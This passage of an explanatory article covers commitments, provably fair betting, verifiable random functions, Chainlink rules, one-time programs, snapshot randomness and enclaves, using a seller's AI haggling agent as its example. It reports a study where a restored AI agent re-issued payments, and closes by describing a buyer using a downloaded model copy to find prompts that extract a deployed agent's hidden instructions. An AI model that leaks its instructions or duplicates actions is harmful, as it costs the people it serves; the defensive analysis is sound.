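- If the reserve is $90, Ana proves that it is above $80, and there is no sale.
- If it is $75, she opens it, and the winner pays $75.
- If it is $60, she proves that it is no higher than $70, and the winner pays $70 without ever learning the reserve.

Canetti and colleagues estimate that a smartwatch could do the arithmetic for examples like these. They also prove that, with heavier cryptography, a seller can commit to any selling rule, prove that it has the properties she claims, and run it without disclosing it.

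This includes random rules. In one example, a buyer who accepts a hidden price of $32 pays $128 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so even a completed sale doesn't reveal the $32. To decide whether the buyer pays, Ana seals the binary digits of a random number and Ben sends her a random number of his own. Wherever his number has a 1, they flip her sealed digit. Ana then proves whether the result is below the hidden price without revealing either number. This is Blum's joint toss with the result kept sealed, and Ana could use it to show that her desk's floor came from a fair draw.

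The proof covers only a single run. If Ben could cancel and rerun the sale whenever he had to pay $128, he would get the item for free after one and a third tries on average, and every proof would be valid. The proof also doesn't stop him from making repeated offers to find a fixed floor.

### Provably fair betting

Online casinos have the largest practical use for sealed randomness, because a gambler can't see the dice and the casino profits when he loses. SatoshiDice took Bitcoin bets and decided them with a secret held on its server. *Game-Theoretic Randomness for Blockchain Games* (2019) describes it as an early gambling platform with hash commitments. According to *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026), players still had to trust the operator to some extent, because it withheld the secret until afterwards.

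A casino's help page, *Provably Fair Commitment Schemes*, defines the three values that sites calling themselves "provably fair" now typically combine. The *server seed* is a long random string from the casino, which shows the player the seed's hash before he bets. The *client seed* is a string that the player can set. The *nonce* is a counter that goes up by one with each bet. *Provably Fair Code* gives the formula for the dice site PrimeDice, which applies a hash keyed with the server seed to the client seed and the nonce. This is much like Ana's construction, with the server seed as the key and the client seed and nonce as the identifier.

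When the player wants to check his results, the casino reveals the server seed. He compares its hash with the one he saw at the start and recomputes every roll.

The casino could still rig its choice of seed. *Is Provably Fair actually fair?* (2020), an anonymous blog post, explains how an operator could do this by grinding, which means trying many server seeds in private, checking the first 30 or so rolls from each, and keeping the ones that favour the house. Suppose a player always bets on a high roll and should win half the time. Out of a million seeds, about four would give him three wins or fewer in his first 30 bets. The casino could publish the hash of one of these, and the seed it later revealed would still match the hash.

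The client seed prevents this only if the player chooses it after the casino has published its hash and the casino can't predict the choice. A new client seed changes all the rolls, so the casino's list of bad seeds is then useless. Degen's *How Commitment Schemes Ensure Fairness*, another casino's help page, claims that the client seed prevents Degen from determining a result alone, but it also says that the player's browser generates the first client seed automatically. If the casino's code controls that seed, a player who never changes it has no protection from grinding.

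The server seed must also stay hidden until the bets are over. The Poker Bank's *What Does "Provably Fair" Mean?* points out that a player who saw it first could try different client seeds. He would then keep one that won. While the server seed is hidden, he can change his client seed as often as he likes and gain nothing, because he pays a stake for every roll. Ana can't let Ben change a client seed, because her agent collects nothing for a refused offer and he could redraw without paying.

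Even with a good client seed, the casino knows both seeds, so it knows each roll before it accepts the bet. It could report a fault whenever a large bet was about to win. One proposed remedy adds a random value that nobody knows yet. rishi_blockrand, a developer promoting such a system on a forum, suggests hashing both seeds together with a future value from drand, a public service that regularly publishes random numbers. CSDB's *CS2 Gambling*, a trade site's review, describes an operator that commits in advance to using the identifier of a future block on a public blockchain.

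A block is a weaker source of randomness, because a miner can discard it and forgo the reward, as one could have done in the Meebits sale. Piasecki (2016), in *Gaming Self-Contained Provably Fair Smart Contract Casinos*, calculated when this is profitable. If miners compete by doing costly computations and the casino returns 98% of stakes on average, cheating on an even bet is profitable only when the stake is more than about 1.04 times the block reward, even if the same block records the bet and decides it. Piasecki found no such protection on a *proof-of-stake* blockchain, where producing another version of a block costs almost nothing.

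Ana could replace Ben's number in the joint toss with a future public value. She would seal her own number, specify in the listing which public value she would use, and combine the two once that value was published. Ben would have nothing to vary, and all buyers would face the same floor.

Ana would still have trouble proving a floor that she computed from her secret key. If she sealed the key and later opened it to prove the floor of desk 12, Ben could compute the floor of everything else she had listed under that key. A casino can reveal its server seed because it then stops using that seed and starts another.

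## Verifiable random functions

If Ana reveals her secret key to prove the floor of desk 12, Ben can compute the floor of everything else she has listed. A *verifiable random function* (VRF) is a pseudorandom function that produces a proof with each output, so Ana can show that $68.50 is the only correct floor for desk 12 without revealing the key.

### Three algorithms and two properties

With an ordinary pseudorandom function, the key holder can announce a false output and nobody will notice. Micali, Rabin and Vadhan (1999), in *Verifiable Random Functions*, list three situations in which this doesn't matter: everyone trusts the key holder, she does best by computing correctly, or she has nothing to gain from lying. For other situations, they propose a function with three algorithms:

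1. *Generate* creates a secret key, which Ana keeps, and a matching public key, which she publishes.
2. *Evaluate* takes the secret key and an input, such as "desk 12", and returns an output and a proof.
3. *Verify* takes the public key, the input, the output and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

*Uniqueness* means that *Verify* accepts at most one output for each input, apart from a negligible chance of error. Their definition requires this for every public key, even one that Ana constructed improperly.

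*Pseudorandomness* means that an output looks random until its proof is revealed. Micali and colleagues define it with a test in which a tester without the secret key requests the outputs and proofs for any inputs he chooses. He then names a new input and receives, with equal probability, either its true output or a random string. The function passes if no tester with realistic computing power can guess correctly which he received noticeably more than half the time. Even if Ben bought a thousand desks and kept all the proofs, they would not help him predict the floor of the next one.

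Most digital signature methods can't replace a verifiable random function, even though only Ana can produce her signatures and anyone can check them. These methods allow many valid signatures on the same message, so she could keep signing "desk 12" until a signature gave her a high floor. Requiring her to compute the random numbers used in signing from a secret wouldn't help, because Ben couldn't check that she had done so.

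Ana could also publish a commitment to her key and prove in zero knowledge that the floor came from it. Micali and colleagues found this awkward because either Ben has to exchange messages with her for every proof, or both have to rely on a shared random string. If Ana picks the string badly, she may be able to prove several floors for one desk, and if Ben picks it badly, the proofs may leak her key.

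Their own construction relies on how hard it is to take roots when arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large number m. Ana publishes m and another number r, and a public rule gives each item its own prime exponent larger than m. The item's value is the number that, when raised to that exponent, leaves remainder r. If m is 33, r is 5 and the exponent for desk 12 is 37, the value is 26. Ben can check this by raising 26 to the 37th power, but to find it he would need the factors of m, which only Ana knows when m has several hundred digits. Because the exponent is a prime larger than m, no item can have two values, whatever m she picks. A further step turns these values into random-looking bits.

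### The elliptic-curve version

*RFC 9381*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, specifies two VRFs in enough detail to program. (Internet engineers publish technical specifications in numbered documents called RFCs. This one is informational, not an official standard.) One VRF uses RSA, a long-established method based on roots like those above. The other uses an *elliptic curve*, a large set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by n means adding n copies of it. A computer can do this quickly even when n has more than 70 digits, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover n from the result.

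Everyone uses the same starting point, B. Ana's secret key is a number x, and her public key is the point Y = xB. To evaluate the function for desk 12, her agent does the following:

1. It hashes "desk 12" to a point H on the curve.
2. It multiplies that point by the secret key to get Γ = xH.
3. It hashes Γ to get the output.

Ben can compute H himself, but without x he can't get from H to Γ. Once the agent sends him Γ, he can hash it to get the output. He still needs to know that Γ contains the same x as Ana's public key, so the agent adds a proof:

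4. It picks a secret number k and computes kB and kH.
5. It hashes Y, H, Γ, kB and kH together to get a number c.
6. It computes s = k + cx, keeping the remainder after division by q, the number of points that B generates.

The agent sends Γ, c and s. Ben computes sB − cY and sH − cΓ. If Γ is correct, the terms with x cancel and leave kB and kH, so hashing them with Y, H and Γ gives c again. If he gets a different number, he rejects the proof.

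Ordinary numbers can stand in for the points if all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. Let B be 1 and x be 7, so Y is 7. On a real curve, Ben couldn't work out x from Y. If desk 12 hashes to H = 20, Γ is 7 × 20 = 140, which leaves 39. With k = 15, kB is 15 and kH is 15 × 20 = 300, which leaves 98. Suppose the hash gives c = 4. Then s is 15 + 4 × 7 = 43. Ben computes 43 − 4 × 7 = 15 and 43 × 20 − 4 × 39 = 704, which leaves 98. These match kB and kH, so his hash is also 4.

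Now suppose Ana prefers another point, Γ′ = x′H, because it gives a higher floor. Whatever multiples k₁B and k₂H she puts into the hash, she needs an s that equals both k₁ + cx and k₂ + cx′. That works only if

c = (k₁ − k₂)/(x′ − x).

She has to choose everything on the right before the hash gives her c. In the versions that Goldberg and colleagues specify, c has 128 bits, so each attempt has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of success.

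This protection disappears if a programmer leaves Γ out of the hash in step 5, a mistake that NCC Group's *Rigging the Vote* (2023) analyses. Ana can then compute c first and choose Γ′ to fit it. In the small example, she hashes 16 instead of 15 as the first multiple. If the hash is again 4, she sends s = 44 and Γ′ = 44 instead of the correct Γ, 39. Ben's program, which has the same fault, computes 44 − 28 = 16 and 44 × 20 − 4 × 44 = 704, which reduces to 98, and accepts the proof. Every new k gives her another proof that passes and another floor, so she can repeat this until a floor is near $100. The fault is easy to miss because honest proofs still pass.

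The number k needs as much protection as the key. If Ana used the same k for two desks, the difference between the two values of s would be x times the difference between the two values of c, and Ben could divide to find x. An agent that took k from an ordinary random-number generator might repeat it after a restart, which would expose the key much as resetting exposed the smart card's secret. Goldberg and colleagues avoid this by computing k from the secret key and H. The agent then gives the same proof for desk 12 after every restart and uses a different k for desk 13.

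### A sale with a proof

Ana's sale now has five steps:

1. **Register.** Ana publishes her public key where she can't change it later.
2. **Identify.** The listing gives the transaction identifier, "desk 12", and the range of floors, $50 to $100.
3. **Lock.** Ben sends an offer that he can't withdraw or change for an hour.
4. **Prove.** The agent sends him Γ, c and s.
5. **Settle.** Ben checks the proof and hashes Γ. He turns the output into a price with the same formula as before and gets $68.50.

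Ana no longer has to seal each desk's floor separately. Micali and colleagues describe the public key as a commitment to the whole function, so registering it once fixes the floor of every desk she lists under it. She can keep using the key after proving a result, whereas a casino has to retire its server seed after revealing it.

The proof reveals the floor, so the agent has to withhold it until the offer is final. Pseudorandomness covers an output only until Ben sees its proof, because he can compute the output directly from the proof. The agent also can't use this proof to show only that the floor was above $60, so Ana would need a separate zero-knowledge proof for that.

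The proof may also reveal the identifier. Goldberg and colleagues warn that anyone with the public key can test guesses for the input against the proof until one matches. If Ana put a customer's name or address in the identifier, publishing the proof alone could expose it.

### Who needs the proof?

Ana needs only the secret seed to stop Ben from redrawing, because the floor stays the same whether or not he can check the calculation.

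The proof mainly protects Ben. A commitment stops Ana from changing the floor after she hears his offer, but she can still deliberately commit to $99. With a VRF, the floor is fixed once the key and the identifier are fixed.

Ana can benefit too, because she earns less when a buyer wrongly believes that the floor is redrawn. Suppose Ben has a hundred sessions and offers $52.26 in each because he thinks each has a new floor. If all the sessions share one floor, that offer has only a 4.5% chance of success, so Ana gains about 10 cents on average and Ben about $2.16. If he knew that the floor was fixed, he could raise his offer until it succeeded, and they would gain about $25 each.

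She can persuade him by publishing the key, the identifier and the rule that the agent follows. If the agent refused $60 in one session and accepted it in the next, the proof would show that one of the two answers broke the rule. But until the agent shows a proof, Ben has to trust her that it follows the rule. A proof after a refusal would remove that doubt, because no other session could validly produce a different floor. However, it would also reveal the floor, as opening a commitment does, so he would know exactly what to offer next.

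### Keys made to cheat

Ana generates her own key, so Ben must consider what she could gain by making a bad one. Goldberg and colleagues distinguish *full uniqueness*, which holds for any public key, from *trusted uniqueness*, which holds only if the key was generated properly. Their RSA version has only trusted uniqueness, and they rule it out for uses where the key holder might cheat.

This is because Ana chooses both the modulus and the exponent in that version. Suppose they are 33 and 5. The numbers 1, 4, 16, 25 and 31 all leave remainder 1 when raised to the fifth power and divided by 33, so an item that hashes to 1 has five valid proofs. If Ana did the same with a modulus of realistic size, only about one item in five would have any proof. She could list only those items and pick the best of five floors for each, for an average of $91.67.

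The elliptic-curve version has full uniqueness, as long as Ben takes the curve and the point B from the specification and not from Ana. But uniqueness doesn't make the single valid output random. If Ana used 0 as her secret key, Γ would be the curve's zero point for every item, so all her items would have the same output. An optional check rejects the resulting public key and a few similar ones. Goldberg and colleagues state that with this check, the output looks random however Ana made the key, provided the input was unpredictable.

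The 1999 definition has no such guarantee. Giunta and Stewart (2024) point out that a dishonest participant might craft keys whose outputs are biased in their favour. This matters for blockchains that use VRFs to decide who adds the next block. In a typical design, each participant evaluates the function on a shared input, and the one with the lowest output adds the block and collects a reward.

Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues, in *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*, found attacks of this kind on nearly all the VRFs they examined, none of which relies on an idealised hash function. In one family, the key contains a separate random number for each binary digit of the input, and the function multiplies together the numbers for the digits that are 1. A cheat can instead use successive powers of one number, α, α², α³ and so on, so that the output depends only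 on the sum of the positions of the 1s. For a 128-digit input, that leaves about 8,000 possible outputs instead of 2^128. Giunta and Stewart proved that simply hashing the output is a sufficient remedy if the hash behaves like a truly random function.

Even a sound VRF can't help if Ana chooses the key after she knows the input. She can generate keys in private, compute the floor of desk 12 under each and register the one she likes best. She needs to try about fifty keys to get a floor above $99. If she knows in advance that she will sell ten desks, the best of a million keys gives an average floor of nearly $95, and with a hundred desks the average is still about $82. Micali and colleagues suggest that a key published late may still be useful when the output is longer than the key, since the owner then has relatively few outputs to choose from, but a price in dollars and cents is much too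 short for this.

### Who chooses the identifier?

Ana assigned the identifier to protect herself from Ben, but this leaves Ben unprotected from her. She knows the secret key, so she can compute the floors for "desk 1" to "desk 1000" and use the label with the highest floor, which averages $99.95. Ben can't search for the label with the lowest floor, because he can't compute any of the floors.

Even if Ana numbered her listings in strict order, she could still choose which item got which number, or pick a key that gave her the prices she wanted for the first few numbers. A better identifier combines the item number with a future public random value, like the one that could replace Ben's number in the joint toss. If the listing specifies the first value that drand publishes after noon on Friday, Ana can't predict the identifier when she registers the key and lists the desk.

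Ana can still withhold the result. At noon on Friday she can compute the floor before anyone else knows it and withdraw the desk if she doesn't like it. If she can relist the desk once, and does so whenever the floor is below $75, the average floor rises from $75 to $81.25. If she can relist it indefinitely, she can get a floor as close to $100 as she likes. The proofs don't reveal this, because she never shows the ones for the low floors.

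A deposit would discourage her, as it would in a coin toss. The rules could also let Ben have the desk for $50 if she fails to produce a valid proof in time, although an honest seller would then have to sell at that price if a breakdown kept her from producing one. Buyers could also insist that she number her listings without gaps, and later ask for the proofs for those she withdrew before anyone made an offer. If most of the withdrawn desks had low floors, buyers would know that she had withdrawn them to draw again.

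In *VRaaS*, Gorman, Hanzlik and colleagues found the same weakness in services that supply random numbers to smart contracts. In some, the customer sees the output before the blockchain records it and holds a secret that the service needs to complete the request. A customer who dislikes the number can withhold the secret and abandon the request. They conclude that a secure service needs two recorded transactions, one for the request and one for the output. If the output went privately to the customer, he could deny receiving it and keep sampling until he got one he liked.

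### Chainlink's rules

Chainlink, whose two-transaction design a developer described after the Meebits exploit, answered 10.5 million VRF requests in 2022, according to Gorman and colleagues. The blockchain verifies each proof before the customer's contract receives the random number. Chainlink says the current version, 2.5, replaced both earlier ones on 29 November 2024.

The proof shows only that the random value was calculated correctly. Developers have to prevent other kinds of cheating themselves, and Chainlink's *VRF Security Considerations* gives rules for this.

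The contract must not let anyone cancel or repeat a request. Each request has its own identifier, so a second request for the same token or prize produces a new number. If a buyer could discard the first number, he could redraw as the Meebits buyer did, and every number would come with a valid proof. Ana's agent doesn't need this rule for restarts, because it uses the same identifier each time and gets the same number. A lottery service can't reuse an identifier, since its customers want a new number for each draw.

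The contract must also stop accepting bids, bets and other inputs once it has requested a number. Suppose a game pays players who correctly bet on odd or even. If it still took bets after the request, someone able to rewrite recent blocks could wait for the number and then insert a winning bet, without having to redraw the number. For the same reason, Ana requires Ben to lock his offer before he sees the floor.

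The service then has to wait for several more blocks before it answers. The input to the function depends on the block that contains the request, so a miner who moves the request to a different block gets a different number. Chainlink compares this to re-rolling dice, because the miner can't foresee the new result. The wait makes a redraw more expensive, though still possible, because the miner has to replace all the blocks added in the meantime. Developers are supposed to choose a waiting time that suits the amount at stake.

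Gorman and colleagues explain that many services include the block's hash in the input to keep the output unbiased even if the service itself is corrupt. Without something unpredictable in the input, the key holder could work out the results of future requests in advance. The hash prevents this, but because miners can tamper with the block, it also gives them an expensive way to redraw.

A block hash without a VRF is much weaker. Chainlink gives the example of a contract that tosses a coin using the last bit of a block's hash. A miner who produces a third of the blocks can see the bit before publishing and throw away his block when the bit is wrong. If he always does so, he wins 60% of the time instead of 50%. With a VRF he can't tell which blocks to throw away, because he doesn't have the key. This protection fails if the key holder tells him the result for each block before he publishes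 it.

If a contract has several requests for random numbers open at once, it must match each number to its request by identifier, because miners can influence the order of delivery. Suppose three buyers are waiting for tokens and the contract gives the first number to the first buyer in line. A miner could then rearrange the deliveries so that a friend got the best of the three numbers, without needing any new draws.

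The code that receives the number must not fail, since Chainlink won't try to deliver it again. Chainlink suggests that this code only store the number and leave anything complicated to a later transaction. If a failed delivery led the contract to make a new request, anyone who could cause the failure could redraw the number.

Developers have broken these rules. Code4rena (2022) reported a high-severity flaw in Forgeries, a project that used Chainlink's random numbers to run prize draws. The contract allowed a redraw after a deadline, and the organiser could rig the draw in favour of chosen participants, including their own account.

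Chainlink's own system had a similar flaw. In late 2022, two researchers showed that the owner of a subscription, the account that pays for the random numbers, could block an unwanted number and reroll until a better one came up. The owner is usually the team running the game or sale, so players would have been the victims. Chainlink's *Supporting the Smart Contract Vulnerability Research Community* (2023) describes the attack as possible only under specific conditions and visible on the blockchain. The company paid the researchers $300,000 and changed the system so it delivers the number even if the owner tries to block it.

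## Copies that contain the key

A secret seed or a verifiable random function protects Ana only while Ben can't read her key. But he might get the whole agent, including the key, if he finds a backup of the machine it runs on or if Ana sends him the program to run on his own computer.

Ben can then compute the floor of desk 12 and of everything else Ana will ever list under that key. A one-offer rule no longer protects her in the bicycle sale or the ultimatum game, because he can offer exactly the floor. If the floor for a line of desks changes every month, he can also compute the next twelve floors and wait for the lowest, which averages $53.85.

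Ana could leave out the key and have the agent draw each floor from fresh random numbers. Ben could then learn only the distribution of floors from a copy on his computer. But he would get a new floor each time he restarted the live agent. If the copy contains everything the agent needs, Ana has to let Ben either look up the draw or replace it.

### Why software can't run only once

If Ana programs the agent to answer one offer and then delete itself, Ben can save a copy first. A counter inside the program doesn't help either, because restoring the copy resets it. Even if she scrambled the code so that nobody could find the key in it, he could still run the program on one offer after another until he found the floor.

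Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *One-Time Programs*, define a program that would solve this problem. A *one-time program* runs on a single input of the user's choice and reveals nothing except the result. They conclude that such a program needs some hardware that the user can't copy, since anyone can copy software and run it again.

The hardware can be very simple. A *one-time memory* is a small device that holds two secret keys. When the user enters a 0 or a 1, the device outputs the matching key and flips an internal switch that prevents any further output. It must be impossible to flip the switch back. The device never reads the other key, so an attacker can't learn that key by measuring the device as it works.

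Ana could use 13 of these devices to check one offer for the desk. Ben states his offer as a number of cents above $50, from 0 to 5,000, which takes 13 binary digits. Ana encrypts the check as a *garbled circuit*, which runs only for someone who has one key for each digit. Each digit has one key for 0 and another for 1, and she puts each pair in its own device.

To offer $60, Ben writes 1,000 in binary as 0001111101000 and enters one digit in each device. The 13 keys he gets let him run the check on that offer only. To try $60.01, he would need the last device's key for 1, but that device has already given him its key for 0.

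If the offer is high enough, the program can also output Ana's signature on the sale, so its only run is a live transaction. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which Alice goes on holiday and leaves her assistant one-time programs that can sign only emails dated September 2008. Ana would have to limit how many sets of devices she handed out, because ten sets would give Ben ten offers.

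The encrypted program is about as large as the number of steps the original takes in the worst case. The method is therefore practical for comparing two prices, but not for running a conversation with a large language model. Ana could protect the floor check this way and leave the haggling to ordinary software.

One-time memory never became a standard part of phones or computers. *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (Eldridge, Goel and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a *counter lockbox*, hardware that releases a stored key to anyone with the right password and deletes the key after too many wrong guesses. Many phones contain one, and cloud services use them to protect backups.

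Eldridge and colleagues' simplest design spreads the two keys for a digit over several lockboxes that allow one guess each. Suppose there are 20, of which ten open with the password 0 and ten with 1, in random order. An honest user who wants the key for 0 tries 0 on all of them, and the ten that open contain what he needs. A cheat who wants both keys must guess right on all 20, and his chance is 1 in 184,756. Their main design uses fewer lockboxes, and they think it may be practical for small inputs, which would include a 13-digit offer.

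### What restored machines repeat

A *virtual machine* is a computer simulated in software, and a *snapshot* is a saved copy of its entire state, including its memory. Restoring the snapshot restarts the machine from that state, with any random numbers it had stored for later use.

Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that this happened with popular web browsers. They took a snapshot of a virtual machine with a browser open, restored it and visited a secure website, then restored it again and visited another. Firefox sent both sites the same secret number in all three trials, on both Windows and Linux, unless the user moved the mouse enough to add new randomness. Chrome did the same on Linux if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot. Since the browser and the site derive their encryption keys from this number, either site could have decrypted the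 browser's traffic with the other.

The risk was greater for web servers. Ristenpart and Yilek restored a machine running Apache, then the most widely used secure web server, five times in each of several set-ups, and compared the runs in pairs. With the VirtualBox software, the server reused the same random number for signing in all ten pairs. With VMware, it did so in zero to six of the ten pairs, depending on timing and on whether the machine corrected its clock. A single repeat lets an attacker compute the server's signing key and impersonate the site. The same attack could expose the key that Ana's agent uses to sign its acceptances.

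Their partial remedy is to hash each random number together with the data the program is about to process. If a restored server then signs a different message, it uses a different number and the signing key stays safe. But this would be a mistake for Ana's floor, because if Ben's offer went into the hash, he could redraw the floor by changing his offer.

### Generation identifiers

Restoring one snapshot many times has since become a normal way to run cloud software. Amazon Web Services (AWS) wanted to do this because preparing a customer's program on a small virtual machine can take up to a minute, while restoring a prepared one can take as little as four milliseconds (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021, *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*). But all machines started from one snapshot begin with the same memory, including the state of their random-number generators.

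One remedy is a *generation identifier*, a number that the host computer's software changes whenever it restores or clones a virtual machine. Programs can check this number and get fresh randomness when it changes. Microsoft introduced the idea in 2012. Brooker and colleagues proposed a version that ordinary Linux programs could read, and a way for programs to mark memory that the system must erase before it takes a snapshot. Ana's agent could mark its key for erasure and fetch it again from a key server after each start, so a stolen snapshot wouldn't contain it.

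Neither mechanism covers the case where a program draws a number before the host clones the machine and uses it afterward. Both copies then use the same number. Brooker and colleagues therefore recommend that something outside the machine hold back its work until the machine has refreshed its randomness.

The generation identifier is now a published standard, UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, which requires a new random identifier after a snapshot restore, a clone or a recovery from backup, but not after an ordinary reboot or pause. Linux uses it to refresh the kernel's random number generator. Chalios (2022), an AWS engineer, pointed out that all the other generators remained identical across clones, and AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024), a set of conference slides, still described the mechanism as "slightly racy". AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises customers to create secrets and random values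 only after a machine has started, and AWS supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, that is safe to use with snapshots.

These remedies prevent reuse by making each copy draw new random values. The manual page for NetBSD's version, *acpivmgenid(4)*, says that the random output of two clones will be "independent". Passwords and signatures need that independence, but it is wrong for Ana's floor. If each of Ben's sessions starts a new machine and the agent draws its floor there, he gets a redraw every time. Without the remedy, all the machines might have drawn the same floor, though reused randomness might also have exposed Ana's signing key. She should use fresh randomness only for things that must never repeat, and keep computing the floor from her secret key.

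An agent could also treat a new identifier as a sign that it has been restored, and refuse to trade until Ana has checked it. This works only if Ben doesn't control the host, because on his own computer he can restore the agent with the old identifier.

AI agents can have the opposite fault to the web servers and fail to repeat a value when they should. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that its operator could return to an earlier checkpoint. A simulated bank recognised repeated payments by a reference number that the agent made up. After each of ten restores, the agent made up a new number and the bank paid twice. The bank never paid twice in ten runs without a restore.

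Zheng and colleagues note that rounding differences in the hardware can change what a model writes even when it is set to always choose the most likely next word. If Ana let the agent name the transaction, each restore could produce a new name, and so a new floor, even if the key were perfectly protected.

### A server that answers once

The simplest way to protect the key is to keep it on a server that only checks offers. Ana's agent sends the server the item number and Ben's offer. The server records the offer, computes the floor, and replies with a refusal or a signed acceptance. Ben can make as many copies of the agent as he likes, but none of them contains the key, and they all have to send his offers to the same server.

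A record of used approvals is as important as the key. Zheng and colleagues also tested single-use approvals that reappeared when they restored an agent. A server that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted it again both times. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse.

Ana has to trust whoever runs the server and maintains its records. If the database fails and she restores last night's backup, today's offers disappear from it and Ben can make another. Zheng and colleagues cite a report of this happening in Vault, a program that stores secrets for companies, where a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. If Ana's key hasn't changed, the damage is limited, because Ben gets another guess at the same floor rather than a new floor. But in the ultimatum game, even one extra guess is expensive for Ana. She could treat every item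 as already used after a restore, though she would lose some sales.

Kaptchuk, Green and Miers (2019) object in *Giving State to the Stateless* that a remote server only moves the problem, since an attacker can roll back the server too. They also point out that devices often outlive the company meant to keep the server running. The first objection is weak when Ana owns the server and Ben can reach it only by sending offers, but it is stronger when the server's operator might be the exploiter, for example if Ana rents the machine from a company that also buys desks.

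### Hardware with a counter

If the agent has to work on Ben's computer without contacting Ana, the key can go in a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave. This is a protected part of a processor that runs a program and is meant to hide its memory even from the computer's owner. Ben can send offers to the enclave but can't read the key.

Ben may still be able to get around the one-offer rule that Ana needs for the bicycle and the ultimatum game. Enclaves usually keep their records in encrypted form on the computer's ordinary disk. Ben can't read or alter the file, but he can replace it with yesterday's copy, which doesn't include today's offer. As Goyal and Sahai point out, a device without a memory can't limit how often someone uses it.

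The usual solution is a *monotonic counter*, a number in the hardware that can only go up. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes how the enclave raises the counter when it updates its records and stores the new value in the encrypted file. If the counter is at 42 and Ben supplies a file marked 41, the enclave rejects it.

A power failure can look the same as an attack. If the computer stops after the counter rises but before the new file is saved, the newest file on disk is one step behind the counter. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) discusses a method that lets the enclave repeat the interrupted step, but only if the step always gives the same result. A floor computed from the key and the item number meets this condition. If the enclave drew the floor from fresh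 random numbers, Ben could cut the power after a refusal and get a redraw.

With this arrangement, Ana has to trust the chip's maker and the counter. Kaptchuk and colleagues cite many attacks that bypassed such protected storage with fairly cheap equipment. A counter normally belongs to a single machine, so Ben could start again if he could move the enclave and its key to a second machine with a new counter. To prevent this, Ana should tie the key to one chip.

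Commercial enclaves also rarely offer good counters, according to *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026). Intel provided counters for some processors, but *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports measurements of only 4 to 17 increments per second. That rate allows several hundred thousand offers a day or more, which would be enough for a furniture shop, but *CRISP* (2024) says limits on the total number of uses also made Intel's counters impractical.

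### A public record of offers

Kaptchuk and colleagues replace the counter with a public ledger, a list to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can remove them. The enclave holds only a key and needs no memory. Adapted to the desk, their method takes four steps:

1. Ben publishes a commitment to his offer for desk 12 on the ledger.
2. The ledger returns a proof that it has published the entry.
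3. Ben gives the enclave the ledger's contents, the proof, and the opened commitment.
4. The enclave checks that this is the first entry for desk 12, computes the floor and answers.

Ben gains nothing by restarting the enclave and giving it an old copy of the ledger. If the copy has no entry for desk 12, the enclave returns no answer. Otherwise, the first entry for desk 12 is the same as before, so he gets the same answer.

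The offer has to be on the ledger before the enclave responds. Kaptchuk and colleagues first consider a version that uses the ledger only to store the enclave's encrypted records, and show that it fails. Ben could submit a new offer with an old copy of the ledger, and the enclave could not detect that it had already responded to an earlier one.

In that design, the enclave computes its random numbers from its key and the user's input, so rerunning a step can't change the result. Ana should use the item number instead of the user's input, so that a second offer on the same item would meet the same floor.

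The method depends on nobody being able to rewrite the ledger or forge its proofs. On many blockchains, forgery is possible but costs a lot of money. Ben could compute a private version of the blockchain in which a different offer for desk 12 comes first, and show that to the enclave. He wouldn't do this to save a few dollars on a desk, but he might if Ana were selling an office building. Even then, as long as the key stayed secret, he would only get another guess at the same draw.

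### Hosted models and published weights

How much of an AI agent Ben can copy depends partly on who has the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the computers of the company that runs it, and Ben can only send messages. Ana can keep the key on her own server, with the program that passes his messages to the model. She should keep the key out of the text the model reads, because the model might repeat it. The cloud company that runs her server can copy its memory, so she has to trust that company or put the key in separate hardware.

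If the developer has published the weights, Ben can download the model, run it as often as he likes and change it. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise assume that the user of a one-time program can read and modify its software part. Ana therefore can't hide a key by training the model to remember it or by including it in the files she distributes. She also can't rely on training the model to answer only one offer, because Ben can start another copy or retrain his own.

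Ben can't learn the floor from published weights if the key and the floor check are kept elsewhere. He can study how the model haggles and practise on his copy, but that copy can't compute the floor of desk 12 or sign a sale. If Ana instead writes the floor into the model's instructions, Ben can use his copy to find messages that make the model reveal its instructions, and then send those messages to her real agent.
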